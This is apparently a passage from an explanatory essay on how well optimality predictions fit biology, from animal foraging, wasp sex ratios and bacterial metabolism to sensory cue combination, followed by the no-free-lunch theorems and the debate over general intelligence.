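He had two main reasons. Animals often prefer a small reward now to a larger one later, even when waiting would earn them more food overall. They also care about risk. In a 1980 experiment by Thomas Caraco and colleagues, small birds called yellow-eyed juncos chose between a steady supply of food and a variable one. They preferred the steady supply when they were getting enough to maintain their weight, and the variable one when they weren't. An animal that maximizes its average intake shouldn't care either way, but one that is trying not to starve should,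 because the variable supply offers its only chance of survival when the steady one isn't enough to live on.

### Could any result count against the theory?

Biologists can respond to results like these by changing the currency, the quantity that the model assumes an animal maximizes. For example, they might replace energy per second with the chance of surviving the night. In *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time*, Pierce and Ollason (1987) argued that this freedom makes it impossible to test whether animals are optimal, because a biologist can always find something that an animal's behavior would maximize. They compared the added assumptions to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers once added to Earth-centered models to match the observed motions of the planets.

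One of their examples was Richard Cowie's 1977 experiment with great tits, small birds that he watched moving between artificial patches in an aviary. The birds stayed longer than the theorem predicted. When Cowie accounted for the different amounts of energy used in traveling and searching, the difference between prediction and behavior was no longer significant. The same kind of adjustment raises the best stay in the 6-second example to 6.9 seconds if each trip uses 10 more units of energy than searching for the same time would. Pierce and Ollason objected that Cowie should have measured the energy use experimentally before concluding that the birds foraged optimally.

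In their reviews, Pyke describes this experiment as agreeing well with the theory once the costs are included, while Nonacs lists it among the cases of overstaying.

Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel replied that Pierce and Ollason had misunderstood the logic of optimality models, but accepted some of the complaints about how biologists test them. Nonacs and Dill (1993), in *Is satisficing an alternative to optimal foraging theory?*, later conceded that nobody had tested whether animals are optimal overall. They said ecologists shouldn't try, because that claim is closer to a definition of perfect adaptation than to a prediction. Biologists can instead test whether an animal maximizes some particular thing, such as energy or safety.

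### Is good enough a better theory?

In 1992, David Ward proposed that animals satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. Herbert Simon had introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe people. Nonacs and Dill objected that no observation could refute Ward's proposal, because every animal that survives and reproduces has done well enough.

Ward had cited their own work on ants as evidence. The ant colonies didn't grow significantly faster on full-strength liquid food than on half-strength food, so he argued that they didn't need to distinguish between the two. But the ants consistently preferred the stronger food when both sources were equally safe.

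In the main experiment, the better food was in a place where some of the ants that went there died. The colonies neither always went there, as they would have to maximize energy, nor always stayed away, as they would have to minimize deaths. The difference in calories between the two places barely predicted their preferences, but the difference in expected colony growth explained 82% of the variation. Colonies used both places equally when the extra growth from the better food roughly made up for the ants that died collecting it. Replacing energy with colony growth as the quantity ants maximize is convincing here because Nonacs and Dill had measured separately how much each food made colonies grow.

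Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, answered the objection that satisficing couldn't be tested. In their model, an animal chooses the option that would still provide enough food even if its estimates were badly wrong. Suppose it has 100 minutes left to feed. It expects 4 units a minute where it is and 5 elsewhere, but moving uses up 50 units. It can therefore expect a net 450 units if it moves and 400 if it stays, so an optimizer moves.

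But suppose the animal needs only 100 units to survive. If it stays, it will get enough even if food comes in 75% more slowly than expected. If it moves, it can tolerate a shortfall of only 70%, because it must first make up the 50 units, so staying is safer. If it needed 300 units, it could tolerate a 25% shortfall by staying and a 30% shortfall by moving, so it should move. The model predicts that animals will overstay when they can easily meet their needs, as they usually can in a laboratory.

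Carmel and Ben-Haim found that 19 of 26 studies fit this prediction, four fit the marginal value theorem and three fit neither. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Nonacs had already surveyed 24 of the studies and the overstaying was well known when Carmel and Ben-Haim built a model to explain it. They also had no measure of how much food the animals needed. A stronger test would vary that need and check whether overstaying changes with it.

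### Hunger, predators and overstaying

Nonacs explained the overstaying as optimal behavior, using a state-dependent model, in which the best decision depends on the animal's condition as well as its surroundings. At each step, a simulated forager either stays in its patch or leaves. It can starve if its reserves run out, and any patch may hide a predator. The longer the forager has gone without an attack, the safer its current patch is likely to be. Moving to another patch carries a 5% risk of death, in addition to the risk that a predator is there. Nonacs calculated the best choice for every combination of reserves, remaining food and danger by working backward from the last step.

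Under all the conditions he tried, foragers using the best strategy stayed in every kind of patch for at least the optimal time under the marginal value theorem, and longer in at least one kind. When the simulation closely matched the theorem's assumptions, foragers that followed the theorem survived 98% as well as those using the best strategy. With hidden predators, they survived only 21% as well. A flat optimum can therefore be falsely reassuring, because a forager that loses little by slightly missing the peak of the curve can still lose a lot if the curve measures the wrong thing.

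In this model, even the predicted direction of travel's effect can be wrong. When travel used more energy, the best strategy was sometimes to leave rich patches slightly earlier rather than later.

The model also implies that well-fed animals should generally stay longer. Nonacs's survey includes a 1993 experiment by Alan Kamil and colleagues in which blue jays overstayed more if they had eaten beforehand. That result fits both his model and Carmel and Ben-Haim's, so it doesn't show whether the jays were optimizing or satisficing.

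Repairs like these can save the theory or make it untestable, depending on how biologists make them. The ant experiment supports a revised theory because the growth measurements could have contradicted it. Nonacs's simulation shows that overstaying can be optimal, but not that real animals overstay for this reason. Many of them overstayed in laboratories without predators. They may plausibly have inherited the habit from ancestors that faced predators, but this is hard to check. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* (2023) similarly suggests that its rats were optimizing for more than food, and calls for experiments that vary food and other factors together. Without such experiments, the explanation could fit almost any length of stay.

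### People who forage

Predators are even less likely to explain why people overstay in computer games. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* (Scholey, Apps and Humphries, 2026) re-analyzed two experiments in which people collected virtual milk or berries, and one in which rats pressed a lever for sugar water. All three groups stayed longer in rich patches and in poor environments, as the theorem predicts, but they also stayed longer than the calculated optimum.

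The theorem implies that a forager should stay equally long in identical patches. But an individual's stays typically varied by about 20 to 50% of their average length, even in the same kind of patch and environment. This variation didn't shrink noticeably from the first half of people's and rats' time in an environment to the second, so it probably wasn't just due to learning. Scholey and colleagues reproduced it with a model in which leaving is partly random and becomes more likely as the reward falls. Random timing may also explain some of the overstaying, since an animal that can't time its departures well should aim to leave late. Tyler Cash-Padgett and Benjamin Hayden argued in 2020 that variability contributes to overstaying.

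Overstaying is common but not universal. In *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* (2023), a large group of rats stayed too long when travel was quick and left too early when it was slow. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025), rats' first visits were close to or below the best length, which was 89 or 147 seconds depending on travel time. Their visits then got longer during each session, reaching nearly twice the optimum in some conditions. Simple ignorance of the task is a poor explanation for this drift, since the rats started near the optimum. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* (2024), only the people overstayed, although the researchers had warned them that searching for every last reward would hurt their results.

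People gathering real food may do better. Pacheco-Cobos, Winterhalder and colleagues (2019), in *Nahua mushroom gatherers use area-restricted search strategies*, used GPS to track mushroom gatherers in Mexico and estimated how long they kept searching an area before giving up. Their behavior matched the theorem's predictions. It isn't clear why people would forage better in a forest than on a screen, but one possibility is that mushroom gatherers have years of practice, like the tennis professionals who came closer to equilibrium than people in a laboratory did.

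### Artificial foragers

Many researchers suspect that animals overstay because they discount the future, meaning that they value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Leaving a patch delays the next reward, so an animal that discounts should leave later than the calculated optimum. This is hard to test on animals because nobody knows their discount rates in advance. In reinforcement learning, where AI agents learn by trial and error to earn more reward, the designers set the discount rate.

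Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues trained 12 deep reinforcement learning agents, three at each of four discount rates, in a simulated world with two patches (*Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, 2022). An agent's reward fell by about 1% with each step it spent in a patch, and arriving at one patch refilled the other. The agents learned to stay almost 10 steps longer in a patch for each extra meter between the patches.

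Like most animals, the agents overstayed, by an average of 15.8 steps when a typical stay was about 122. Wispinski and colleagues then calculated the best time to leave for each discount rate. The agents overstayed that time by only 0.9 steps, which was not significantly different from zero. With only 12 agents, the test could have missed an error of a few steps. But it avoids Pierce and Ollason's objection, because the researchers had fixed the discount rates before training and couldn't choose them to fit the results.

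Other agents have done much worse. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained three kinds of agent on a similar task. One learned a world model, which let it predict what would happen next. Its average stays were close to the theorem's optimum but tended to be slightly too long. A second agent, trained without a world model using a method called PPO, stayed far too long, and its average stay was longest in the layout where it should have been shortest. A third agent, also without a world model, failed to learn the task.

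Fonseca and colleagues credit the world model for the difference. However, Wispinski's agents came close to their optimum without one, and Fonseca and colleagues hadn't tuned the settings of any of the three methods, so the two poor results may have had other causes. Whatever the cause, all three agents trained on the same task with the same reward, so knowing their goal wouldn't have been enough to predict when they would leave a patch.

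## Which optimality predictions in biology have matched the numbers?

Foraging theory usually predicts the direction of behavior correctly but not the exact value. Some other predictions in biology have come much closer to the measured values, and the best known of these concern how many sons and daughters an animal should have.

### Why the sexes are about equally common

Ronald Fisher explained in 1930 why natural selection should lead to roughly equal numbers of males and females. *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (Hamilton, 1967) sets out the argument. If males are rarer than females, an average male has more offspring than an average female, because every animal has one father and one mother. Parents with a genetic tendency to have sons therefore get more grandchildren, so the tendency spreads and males become more common. The advantage disappears when the sexes are equally common, and the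 same reasoning applies to daughters when females are rarer.

The population is in equilibrium when parents spend the same total effort on sons as on daughters. If a son takes twice as much food to raise as a daughter, there should be one son for every two daughters.

The many species with equal numbers of males and females are weak evidence for this argument. In mammals and birds, chromosomes determine sex, and the random way they separate would produce about half of each anyway. A better test would use a species for which the theory predicts an unequal ratio.

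### When brothers compete

Fisher's argument assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. William Hamilton worked out the best share of sons when males compete only with their neighbors. Suppose n mothers lay their eggs in the same place, the young mate there, and only the daughters leave. A mother's sons then compete partly with each other, so she should have fewer of them. Hamilton's formula for the share of sons is (n − 1)/(2n), which is a quarter for two mothers and two fifths for five.

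For example, suppose every mother in a population lays 50 sons and 50 daughters, with two mothers at each site. Each mother passes on her genes through her daughters and her sons' matings, so her score is 50 plus 50, or 100. If one mother lays 25 sons and 75 daughters instead, her site has 75 sons and 125 daughters, so her sons get about 42 matings and her score rises to about 117. Her neighbor gains even more, but both are competing with a whole population that still averages 100. Once everyone lays 25 sons and 75 daughters, each mother scores 150, and one who switches to 20 or 30 sons scores about 149.

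In general, if one mother lays a share x of sons and the others at her site lay a share r, her score per egg is

(1 − x) + x × [n − x − (n − 1)r] ÷ [x + (n − 1)r].

The first part counts her daughters and the second counts her sons' matings. At equilibrium she can't gain by departing from what the others do, so the derivative with respect to x must be zero when x = r. This gives 1 − 2r − 1/n = 0, so r = (n − 1)/(2n).

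### Counting wasps in figs

Wasps are ideal for testing the formula because a mother can control the sex of each egg. Fertilized eggs become daughters and unfertilized ones become sons. In such species, inbreeding makes mothers more closely related to their daughters than to their sons, which slightly lowers the predicted share of sons, from 25% to 21% if there are always two mothers.

Fig wasps also come close to the setting Hamilton imagined. One or a few mothers crawl into a fig to lay their eggs. In most species, the sons mate inside the fig and never leave it. According to *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* (2009), broods typically contain about 10% sons with one mother, 25% with two and 40% with four. The simple formula gives 25% for two mothers and 37.5% for four. For one mother it gives zero, which Hamilton took to mean just enough sons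 to mate with all the daughters. Fig wasp males must also chew an exit tunnel for the females, so the theory makes no exact prediction for lone mothers.

The predictions fit less well in closer comparisons. In 1985 Edward Allen Herre extended the sex-ratio formula to fig wasp species in which the number of mothers varies from fig to fig, and his study became a standard example of a successful optimality prediction. But *Hierarchical selection theory and sex ratios. II* (Frank, 1985) found strong support only for the predicted directions of change, with consistently fewer sons than earlier models predicted.

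Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, combined 36 data sets from 25 species. The directional prediction failed in only two of the 33 data sets that included figs with two mothers. On average, the share of sons was 1.5 percentage points below the predicted value in broods with two mothers and 4.3 points below it in broods with three. That would be a good result for most foraging models, but random variation can't explain the shortfall, which appeared in 17 of the 20 species with data on three mothers.

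Steven Orzack has objected that most of these studies compare averages, while the theory concerns individual mothers. If the theory predicted 25% sons, and half the mothers produced 10% sons and the other half 40%, the average would match the prediction even though no individual mother did.

### A simple habit that looks like calculation

Fig wasps don't need a formula to adjust the sex ratio of their offspring, because they lay most of their sons first. In *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015) killed mothers of five species after an hour of laying. Sons made up 66 to 70% of these mothers' offspring, compared with 14 to 21% when mothers lived their full lives.

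Suppose a wasp always lays 20 sons and then up to 180 daughters. If she is alone in a fig, 10% of her offspring are sons. If a second mother leaves her room for only 80 eggs, she lays 20 sons and 60 daughters, which is the 25% Hamilton predicted. This is a clear case for the as-if reading, although the habit doesn't fully explain the ratios in about half of the species studied, where mothers also lay extra sons when they share a fig.

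An animal that follows a fixed habit can miss the optimum in situations where calculation would have found it. Greeff, Mnguni and Warren (2025), in *Historical constraints and heterospecific interference lead to maladaptive sex ratio changes*, studied a wasp that pollinates the sycamore fig. They let one mother into each fig half an hour after a female of another species had entered. The other female's young don't compete with hers for mates, so she should still lay only the few sons that a lone mother needs. Instead, she laid fewer eggs, almost entirely because she laid fewer daughters, so her share of sons went up. The experiment had only 20 broods, but in South Africa's Kruger National Park, about 30% of the figs this species used also contained mothers of another species that could interfere in this way.

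Small errors in the number of sons reduce a wasp's reproductive success very little. By Greeff and Kjellberg's calculation, if two mothers lay 210 eggs each, the best number of sons is 45, but any number from 42 to 48 gives a mother at least 99.9% of the best result. A lone mother who lays 10% sons instead of half raises her success by 80%. Selection therefore strongly affects whether wasps favor daughters, but only weakly affects exactly how much. In a species that Greeff and Newman (2010) studied, mothers adjusted their proportion of sons to both their own number of eggs and the other mother's, and their remaining errors typically reduced their success by about 1%.

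### Wasps and birds with poor information

Parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in or on other insects, provide a different test. Suppose one mother has already laid 10 sons and 90 daughters on a host when a second arrives. If the second has only 10 eggs to lay, she should make them all sons, since they will mate with half of the 90 daughters. If she can lay 100 eggs, the best number of sons is about 22. In 1980, John Werren found that second mothers of the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* did lay a higher share of sons when they laid few eggs compared with the first.

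Many other parasitoids lay one egg per host. They should put daughters on large hosts and sons on small ones, because daughters benefit more from growing big. Some of these species kill or paralyze the host immediately, so its size is a good guide to how much food the young wasp will have. In others the host keeps growing, so its size is a poorer guide. West and Sheldon predicted that the first group would adjust sex ratio to host size more, and combined 65 studies to check this in *Constraints in the Evolution of Sex Ratio Adjustment* (2002). Host size explained 19% of the variation in sex ratio in the first group and 5% in the second.

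They also found that birds shift their sex ratios in the predicted direction, even though chromosomes determine a bird's sex. The shifts explained 3 to 18% of the variation among families. *Sex-ratio adjustment when relatives interact* (West, Shuker and Sheldon, 2005) found larger adjustments where relatives compete or cooperate than in response to other conditions. So sex-ratio theory correctly predicts the direction of shifts in a wide range of animals, but it comes close to the exact numbers only in special cases.

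### Bacteria that evolved toward a calculated optimum

In *Escherichia coli K-12 undergoes adaptive evolution*, Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson (2002) calculated where evolution would take the bacteria before letting them evolve. Their method, flux balance analysis, starts from a list of the chemical reactions a cell can carry out. The method requires the cell to use up each internal substance as fast as it makes it, and limits how much food and oxygen the cell can take in. A computer then finds the reaction rates that produce the most new cell material within these constraints.

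Suppose a cell gets 10 units of energy from each unit of sugar it burns with 6 units of oxygen, and 2 from each unit it ferments without oxygen. If it has 10 units of sugar and 30 of oxygen, it gets the most energy by burning 5 units of sugar and fermenting the other 5. The real calculation works the same way with hundreds of reactions.

*E. coli* already used several foods about as efficiently as the calculation allowed, but it grew poorly on glycerol. The researchers kept it growing on glycerol for 40 days, or about 700 generations. Its growth rate rose from 0.23 to 0.55 per hour, cutting its doubling time from three hours to about 75 minutes, and its metabolism came close to the calculated optimum. A second culture evolved to nearly the same point, and another 300 generations produced no further change. The researchers had not adjusted the model to fit these results.

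This point prediction is impressive but incomplete. Harcombe, Delaney and colleagues (2013) explain in *The Ability of Flux Balance Analysis to Predict Evolution of Central Metabolism* that the method can't predict how fast a cell will take in food. Researchers have to measure that rate before the method can calculate the most growth the cell could achieve at that rate, so nobody could have calculated the figure of 0.55 from the starting bacteria alone.

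Harcombe and colleagues also checked the method against the rates of individual metabolic pathways in three other evolution experiments:

| *E. coli* growing on | Populations | Generations | Movement relative to the calculated optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 10 | 50,000 | Slightly away |
| Lactate, a poor food | 7 | 900 | Toward |
| Glucose, with one enzyme missing | 3 pairs | 600–800 | Mixed |

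The populations with 50,000 generations to adapt did worst. They grew 45% faster than their ancestor, but their pathways became about 0.8% less efficient at turning food into cells. Selection in these flasks favored fast growth over efficiency because any food that one cell saved was available to its competitors. The method predicts well when a cell starts out using its food inefficiently, because becoming more efficient then also makes it grow faster. The glucose ancestor was already close to the optimum, so its descendants had little to gain from efficiency.

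The method also failed for *Lactobacillus plantarum*, a bacterium that ferments food. Teusink, Wiersma and colleagues (2009) explain in *Understanding the Adaptive Growth Strategy of Lactobacillus plantarum by In Silico Optimisation* that the bacterium turns sugar into lactate even when another route would yield more growth. But after the researchers let it adapt to glycerol, an unusual food for it, its metabolism closely matched the method's prediction.

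### Do bacteria waste energy?

If cells got as much growth as possible from their food, they would avoid futile cycles, in which reactions undo each other and use up energy. For example, one *E. coli* enzyme uses a molecule of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, to attach a phosphate group to a sugar, and another removes the phosphate without recovering the ATP. Cells limit this kind of waste. When energy is short, the molecule AMP builds up and inhibits the second enzyme.

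But bacteria sometimes waste energy. James Russell and Gregory Cook described in 1995 how bacteria with plenty of food but too little of some other nutrient often burn off the surplus. *Streptococcus bovis*, which lives in the stomachs of cattle, pumps protons out through its membrane and lets them flow back in. This may do little harm when something other than energy limits growth, and might even help by using up food that competitors would otherwise eat. However, isotope-tracing experiments have found energy-wasting "futile cycles" even in slow-growing *E. coli* that were short of glucose. A general prediction that evolution eliminates such cycles would therefore be wrong, although cells keep many of them under control.

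### Combining sight and touch

Natural selection can bring behavior close to an optimum, and learning could do the same for perception, because people reach for objects all day and quickly find out when they have misjudged one.

Suppose you judge the height of a block by sight and touch. Your visual estimates have a standard deviation of 3 mm, and your touch estimates have a standard deviation of 6 mm. If the errors are independent, the most precise weighted average gives each sense a weight proportional to 1 divided by its variance. Here the ratio is 1/9 to 1/36, so sight gets 80% of the weight and touch 20%. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.7 mm. A simple average would have a standard deviation of 3.4 mm, worse than using sight alone.

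Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested this rule in 2002 with a device that let people see and feel a virtual ridge. They measured the precision of each sense separately, then used those measurements to calculate how people should combine the two, without fitting any parameters to the combined judgments. People's judgments matched the calculation closely. When the experimenters made the image noisier, people relied more on touch, by about the predicted amount.

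Later research has found both successes and failures. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (2019) describes near-optimal weighting as the general view among researchers who study the senses. But *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019) cites many experiments in which people gave one sense too much weight, and others in which they did not account for unequal rewards when searching for a target. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed a wide range of such errors in 2018. A common one is shifting too little toward an answer that is more likely to be correct or pays better.

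Most experiments offer only two possible answers, which may make people look better than they are. *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (Yeon and Rahnev, 2020) found in four experiments with more alternatives that people lost most of the information from their senses before deciding.

### What the successes have in common

In the best cases, the quantity being maximized is close to reproductive success. Hamilton's formula counts daughters and matings, whereas the energy a foraging animal collects is only one of the things it needs to survive. The animal or person also has only one quantity to set, such as the share of sons or the weight given to touch. *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis* attributes part of sex-ratio theory's success to this simplicity. Large errors are harmful or quickly noticed, and researchers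 can measure the relevant conditions before predicting behavior.

Such patterns are easy to find after seeing the results, but West and Sheldon predicted which wasps would adjust more, so their comparison is better evidence. They argue that precision should improve only while the benefits of further improvement outweigh the drawbacks. The bacteria fit less neatly, since a cell has to set hundreds of reaction rates. But the glycerol experiment mainly tested one summary of those rates, the balance between food and oxygen. Predictions about separate pathways have a more mixed record.

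Animals with intransitive preferences are a harder test. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes experiments in which honeybees chose between artificial flowers, where longer flowers held stronger sugar water. Some of the bees' preferences were circular. This could happen if a bee picks the shorter flower when two are similar in sweetness, but the sweeter one when the difference is large. The proposed explanation can accommodate this, because the bee must weigh length against sweetness and probably loses little by choosing wrongly between similar flowers. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) reports that male fruit flies ranked females transitively and had more offspring as a result. This also fits the explanation, since choosing a mate affects reproduction more directly than choosing a flower does.

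*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004) attributes some apparent inconsistencies to differences in the animals' condition, like the hunger that changed the juncos' preferences, so these choices may not be mistakes.

Pigeons and starlings are harder to explain. *To know or not to know?* reviews experiments in which they preferred an option that signalled early whether food was coming, even though they couldn't use the information and the option was five times less profitable. The payoffs were in food and controlled by the experimenters, and the birds could learn from repeated trials, yet their error was large and persistent.

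*Irrational choice and the value of information* (2015) defends optimality models against findings like this one by arguing that the models describe how animals evolved to behave in nature. A wild bird that learns no food is coming can leave and search elsewhere, so a preference for early information would usually be useful. The birds may therefore be following a good rule in the wrong setting, like fig wasps that share a fig with another species. But Greeff and colleagues could count how often wasps share figs this way in the wild, and the argument about the birds would be stronger with a similar measurement of how often early information helps them find food.

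## Did theorems about learning foresee which machine learning methods would work?

The pigeons and starlings that gave up food for useless information may have been following a rule that works in the wild but not in the laboratory. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that every learning method has a similar weakness, because whatever helps it on some problems must hurt it on others. Since the 1990s, people have used these theorems to forecast that no single method could do well on many kinds of problem, but machine learning has moved toward single methods that do.

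### Counting the possibilities

In *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) judged methods that learn from labeled examples only on inputs outside those examples. He showed that for any two methods A and B there are, loosely speaking, "as many" possible truths for which A does better as for which B does.

Suppose a program has to learn at which of an oven's five settings a loaf of bread burns. It has seen three loaves, which came out fine at settings 1 and 2 and burnt at setting 4. Four possible truths fit these examples:

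| Setting 1 (seen) | Setting 2 (seen) | Setting 3 | Setting 4 (seen) | Setting 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | fine | fine | burnt | fine |
| fine | fine | fine | burnt | burnt |
| fine | fine | burnt | burnt | fine |
| fine | fine | burnt | burnt | burnt |

Whether the program guesses that bread will burn or be fine at setting 5, it is right in two of the four cases. The same is true for setting 3, so no way of using the three examples does better than tossing a coin.

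The general proof uses the same count. With n inputs, k labels and m examples, kⁿ⁻ᵐ possible labelings of the inputs fit the data. For any unseen input, each label is correct in exactly 1/k of these labelings.

Nobody who has burnt a loaf at setting 4 would expect a good one at setting 5. The result depends on averaging uniformly over all possible functions, which gives the two rows of the table where bread comes out well at setting 5 as much weight as the two where it burns. If we assume that bread that burns at one setting also burns at any hotter one, only the two rows where it burns at setting 5 remain, and only the outcome at setting 3 is still uncertain. This assumption is an inductive bias, meaning anything that leads a learning method to prefer some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well.

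A uniform average amounts to a strong assumption about the world, though it may look like a neutral way of admitting ignorance. It treats every unseen label as a coin toss, unrelated to anything the learner has observed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, cite a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues that described this as the definition of a random universe, where learning is impossible.

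Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for programs that look for the best option by trying one after another. Such a program is like a hiker looking for the highest point of a mountain range in thick fog. Averaged over every possible landscape, walking uphill works no better than walking downhill or wandering at random, if repeat visits to a spot aren't counted. In nearly all of those landscapes, the height of one spot doesn't help predict the height of the next.

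The theorems also cover methods for choosing between methods. In cross-validation, a researcher tries several methods on examples held back from training and picks the one that does best. Wolpert's "anti-cross-validation" picks the one that does worst, and it works equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) finds it hard to imagine a scientist using anti-cross-validation, but points out that nobody has formally stated the assumption that makes cross-validation better.

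Wolpert's 1996 paper denied that all methods are equivalent in practice, and he later wrote that the theorems aren't an argument for assuming that real problems are uniformly distributed. But he and Macready warned users to be very wary of generalizing from a method's success on a few sample problems. They added that structure in real problems justifies a particular method only if someone knows the structure and builds it into the method.

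### A special method for every problem?

Other people turned this advice into a forecast that every problem needs a method built for it. *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) complains that many people in machine learning cite Wolpert's theorem, often without having read it, to show that one model can't be the best at everything. The forecast follows from the theorem only if real problems have so little in common that a method suited to one won't suit the next.

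For a while, it seemed reasonable to predict that machine learning methods would become more specialized as they improved. Engineers designed image features by hand for computer vision and used quite different tools to analyze text. Neural networks with fewer built-in assumptions then replaced many of these systems, and researchers now use one design, the transformer, for text, images and tables of data. Methods became more general as they improved, so the prediction was wrong about the direction of change.

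Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer an explanation based on simplicity. A dataset's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. Random data almost never has a short description, since at most one in 512 random strings can be shortened by ten bits or more. The uniform average therefore consists almost entirely of problems with no pattern to find.

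Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of various real datasets, and most shrank far more than random labels could. To test whether different subjects share the same kind of structure, they took tables of data on topics such as airline delays and online advertising and turned each row into a small image, with one pixel per column. They then trained networks designed for photographs to predict the labels. These networks are built on the assumption that neighboring pixels are related, which was false here. The networks still performed well, and their bias toward simple solutions could account for most of their accuracy.

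Language models are also biased toward simplicity. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, gave much higher probability to number sequences that a short formula can generate, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, than to those that need a long one. Larger versions had a stronger bias. The model could have learned this from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights. These too produced simple strings of ten symbols far more often than complicated ones.

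Strings of ten symbols are very different from practical tasks, and the tables don't represent every problem people might care about. But the experiments and the success of transformers are together good evidence against the bridging assumption. Many real problems have enough in common for one bias to help with all of them.

### Could evolution work?

William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, applied the theorems to biology in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*. He argued that if evolution is a search for fit organisms, and no search beats random guessing on average, then evolution couldn't have produced complex life without a designer's help.

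Wolpert replied that Dembski's arguments were "fatally informal and imprecise" and "written in jello." *Icons of ID* (The Panda's Thumb, 2004) quotes this reply and reports that Dembski later seemed to rely less on the theorems. Wolpert and the biologist Allen Orr also objected that evolution is more complicated than the search in the theorem. A later defender of Dembski took this as an admission that the theorem would at least stop a simple version of evolution from working, according to *Criticisms of Dembski's No Free Lunch go unnoticed... again and again* (The Panda's Thumb, 2011).

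The theorem averages over every possible way of assigning fitness to genes. In nearly all of these assignments, one small mutation is as drastic as replacing the whole genome with a random one. Children are born with dozens of new mutations and are usually about as healthy as their parents, so the theorem's premise is false for living things.

Dembski was right that evolution needs some match between the search and the problem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with imaginary creatures, each born with a fixed response to every possible test. If the population contains every set of responses equally often, the creatures that survive three days of tests do no better than chance on a new test on the fourth. But the match doesn't have to come from a designer. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that molecules form simple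 machines more often than complicated ones, which gives natural selection a bias to start from.

### Is general intelligence impossible?

In December 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that humans seem general only to themselves. He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they can't remember and explore enough moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialize to some degree, but argued that brains and large AI models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

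LeCun and three co-authors replied to Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if he is right in principle, limited time and memory restrict people to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem as a reason no AI system could be good at every computable task.

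The theorem rules out much less than this debate might suggest. It shows only that no method can beat guessing on average over all possible functions. Nearly all of those functions have no pattern, and no one would ever need to learn them, so a system could fail on almost every possible function and still do every job that people do.

However, the theorem does show a gap in Hassabis's reply, because being able to compute any function is different from being able to learn it from limited examples. A program that can represent all 32 possible ways for the oven to behave still has to guess about setting 5 if it has no bias. More data would settle the question only if it included a loaf baked at setting 5, which would leave nothing to predict.

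Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it spread its effort over infinitely many. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which doesn't involve energy. And they assume that effort spent on one task doesn't help with others, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments on simplicity.

Majumdar (2026) argues more carefully, in *The Relativity of AGI*, that calling a system general is meaningless unless we specify a range of tasks and how often each comes up. This is sensible, but it gives no reason to expect AI to stay narrow. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves recommend aiming for systems that can learn to outperform humans at anything important. Since the theorem permits such systems, much of the dispute is about whether "general" is the right word for them.

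### Where the bias comes from

Without relying on the uniform average, Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that in most standard settings, any method that works from data alone does badly on some problem that another method does well on. For example, a program that assumes heat burns bread would fail with an oven whose highest setting is broken, while a program with the opposite assumption would succeed. So every learner needs an inductive bias, though the theorem doesn't show which one or how narrow it must be.

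They also explain why it is reasonable to prefer cross-validation to its opposite, anti-cross-validation. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate explanations that the user chooses. We can expect such a method to find one of the better candidates, but not to succeed when all of them are bad. There are proofs in learning theory that cross-validation finds one of the better candidates, but none that anti-cross-validation does.

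Ebtekar and colleagues ask why anyone should trust a bias toward simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues' evidence is that it has worked so far. Concluding that it will keep working means generalizing from experience, and the counting proof applies to that generalization too. However many problems we have seen, the next one could be anything. There is also no neutral standard of simplicity, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in.

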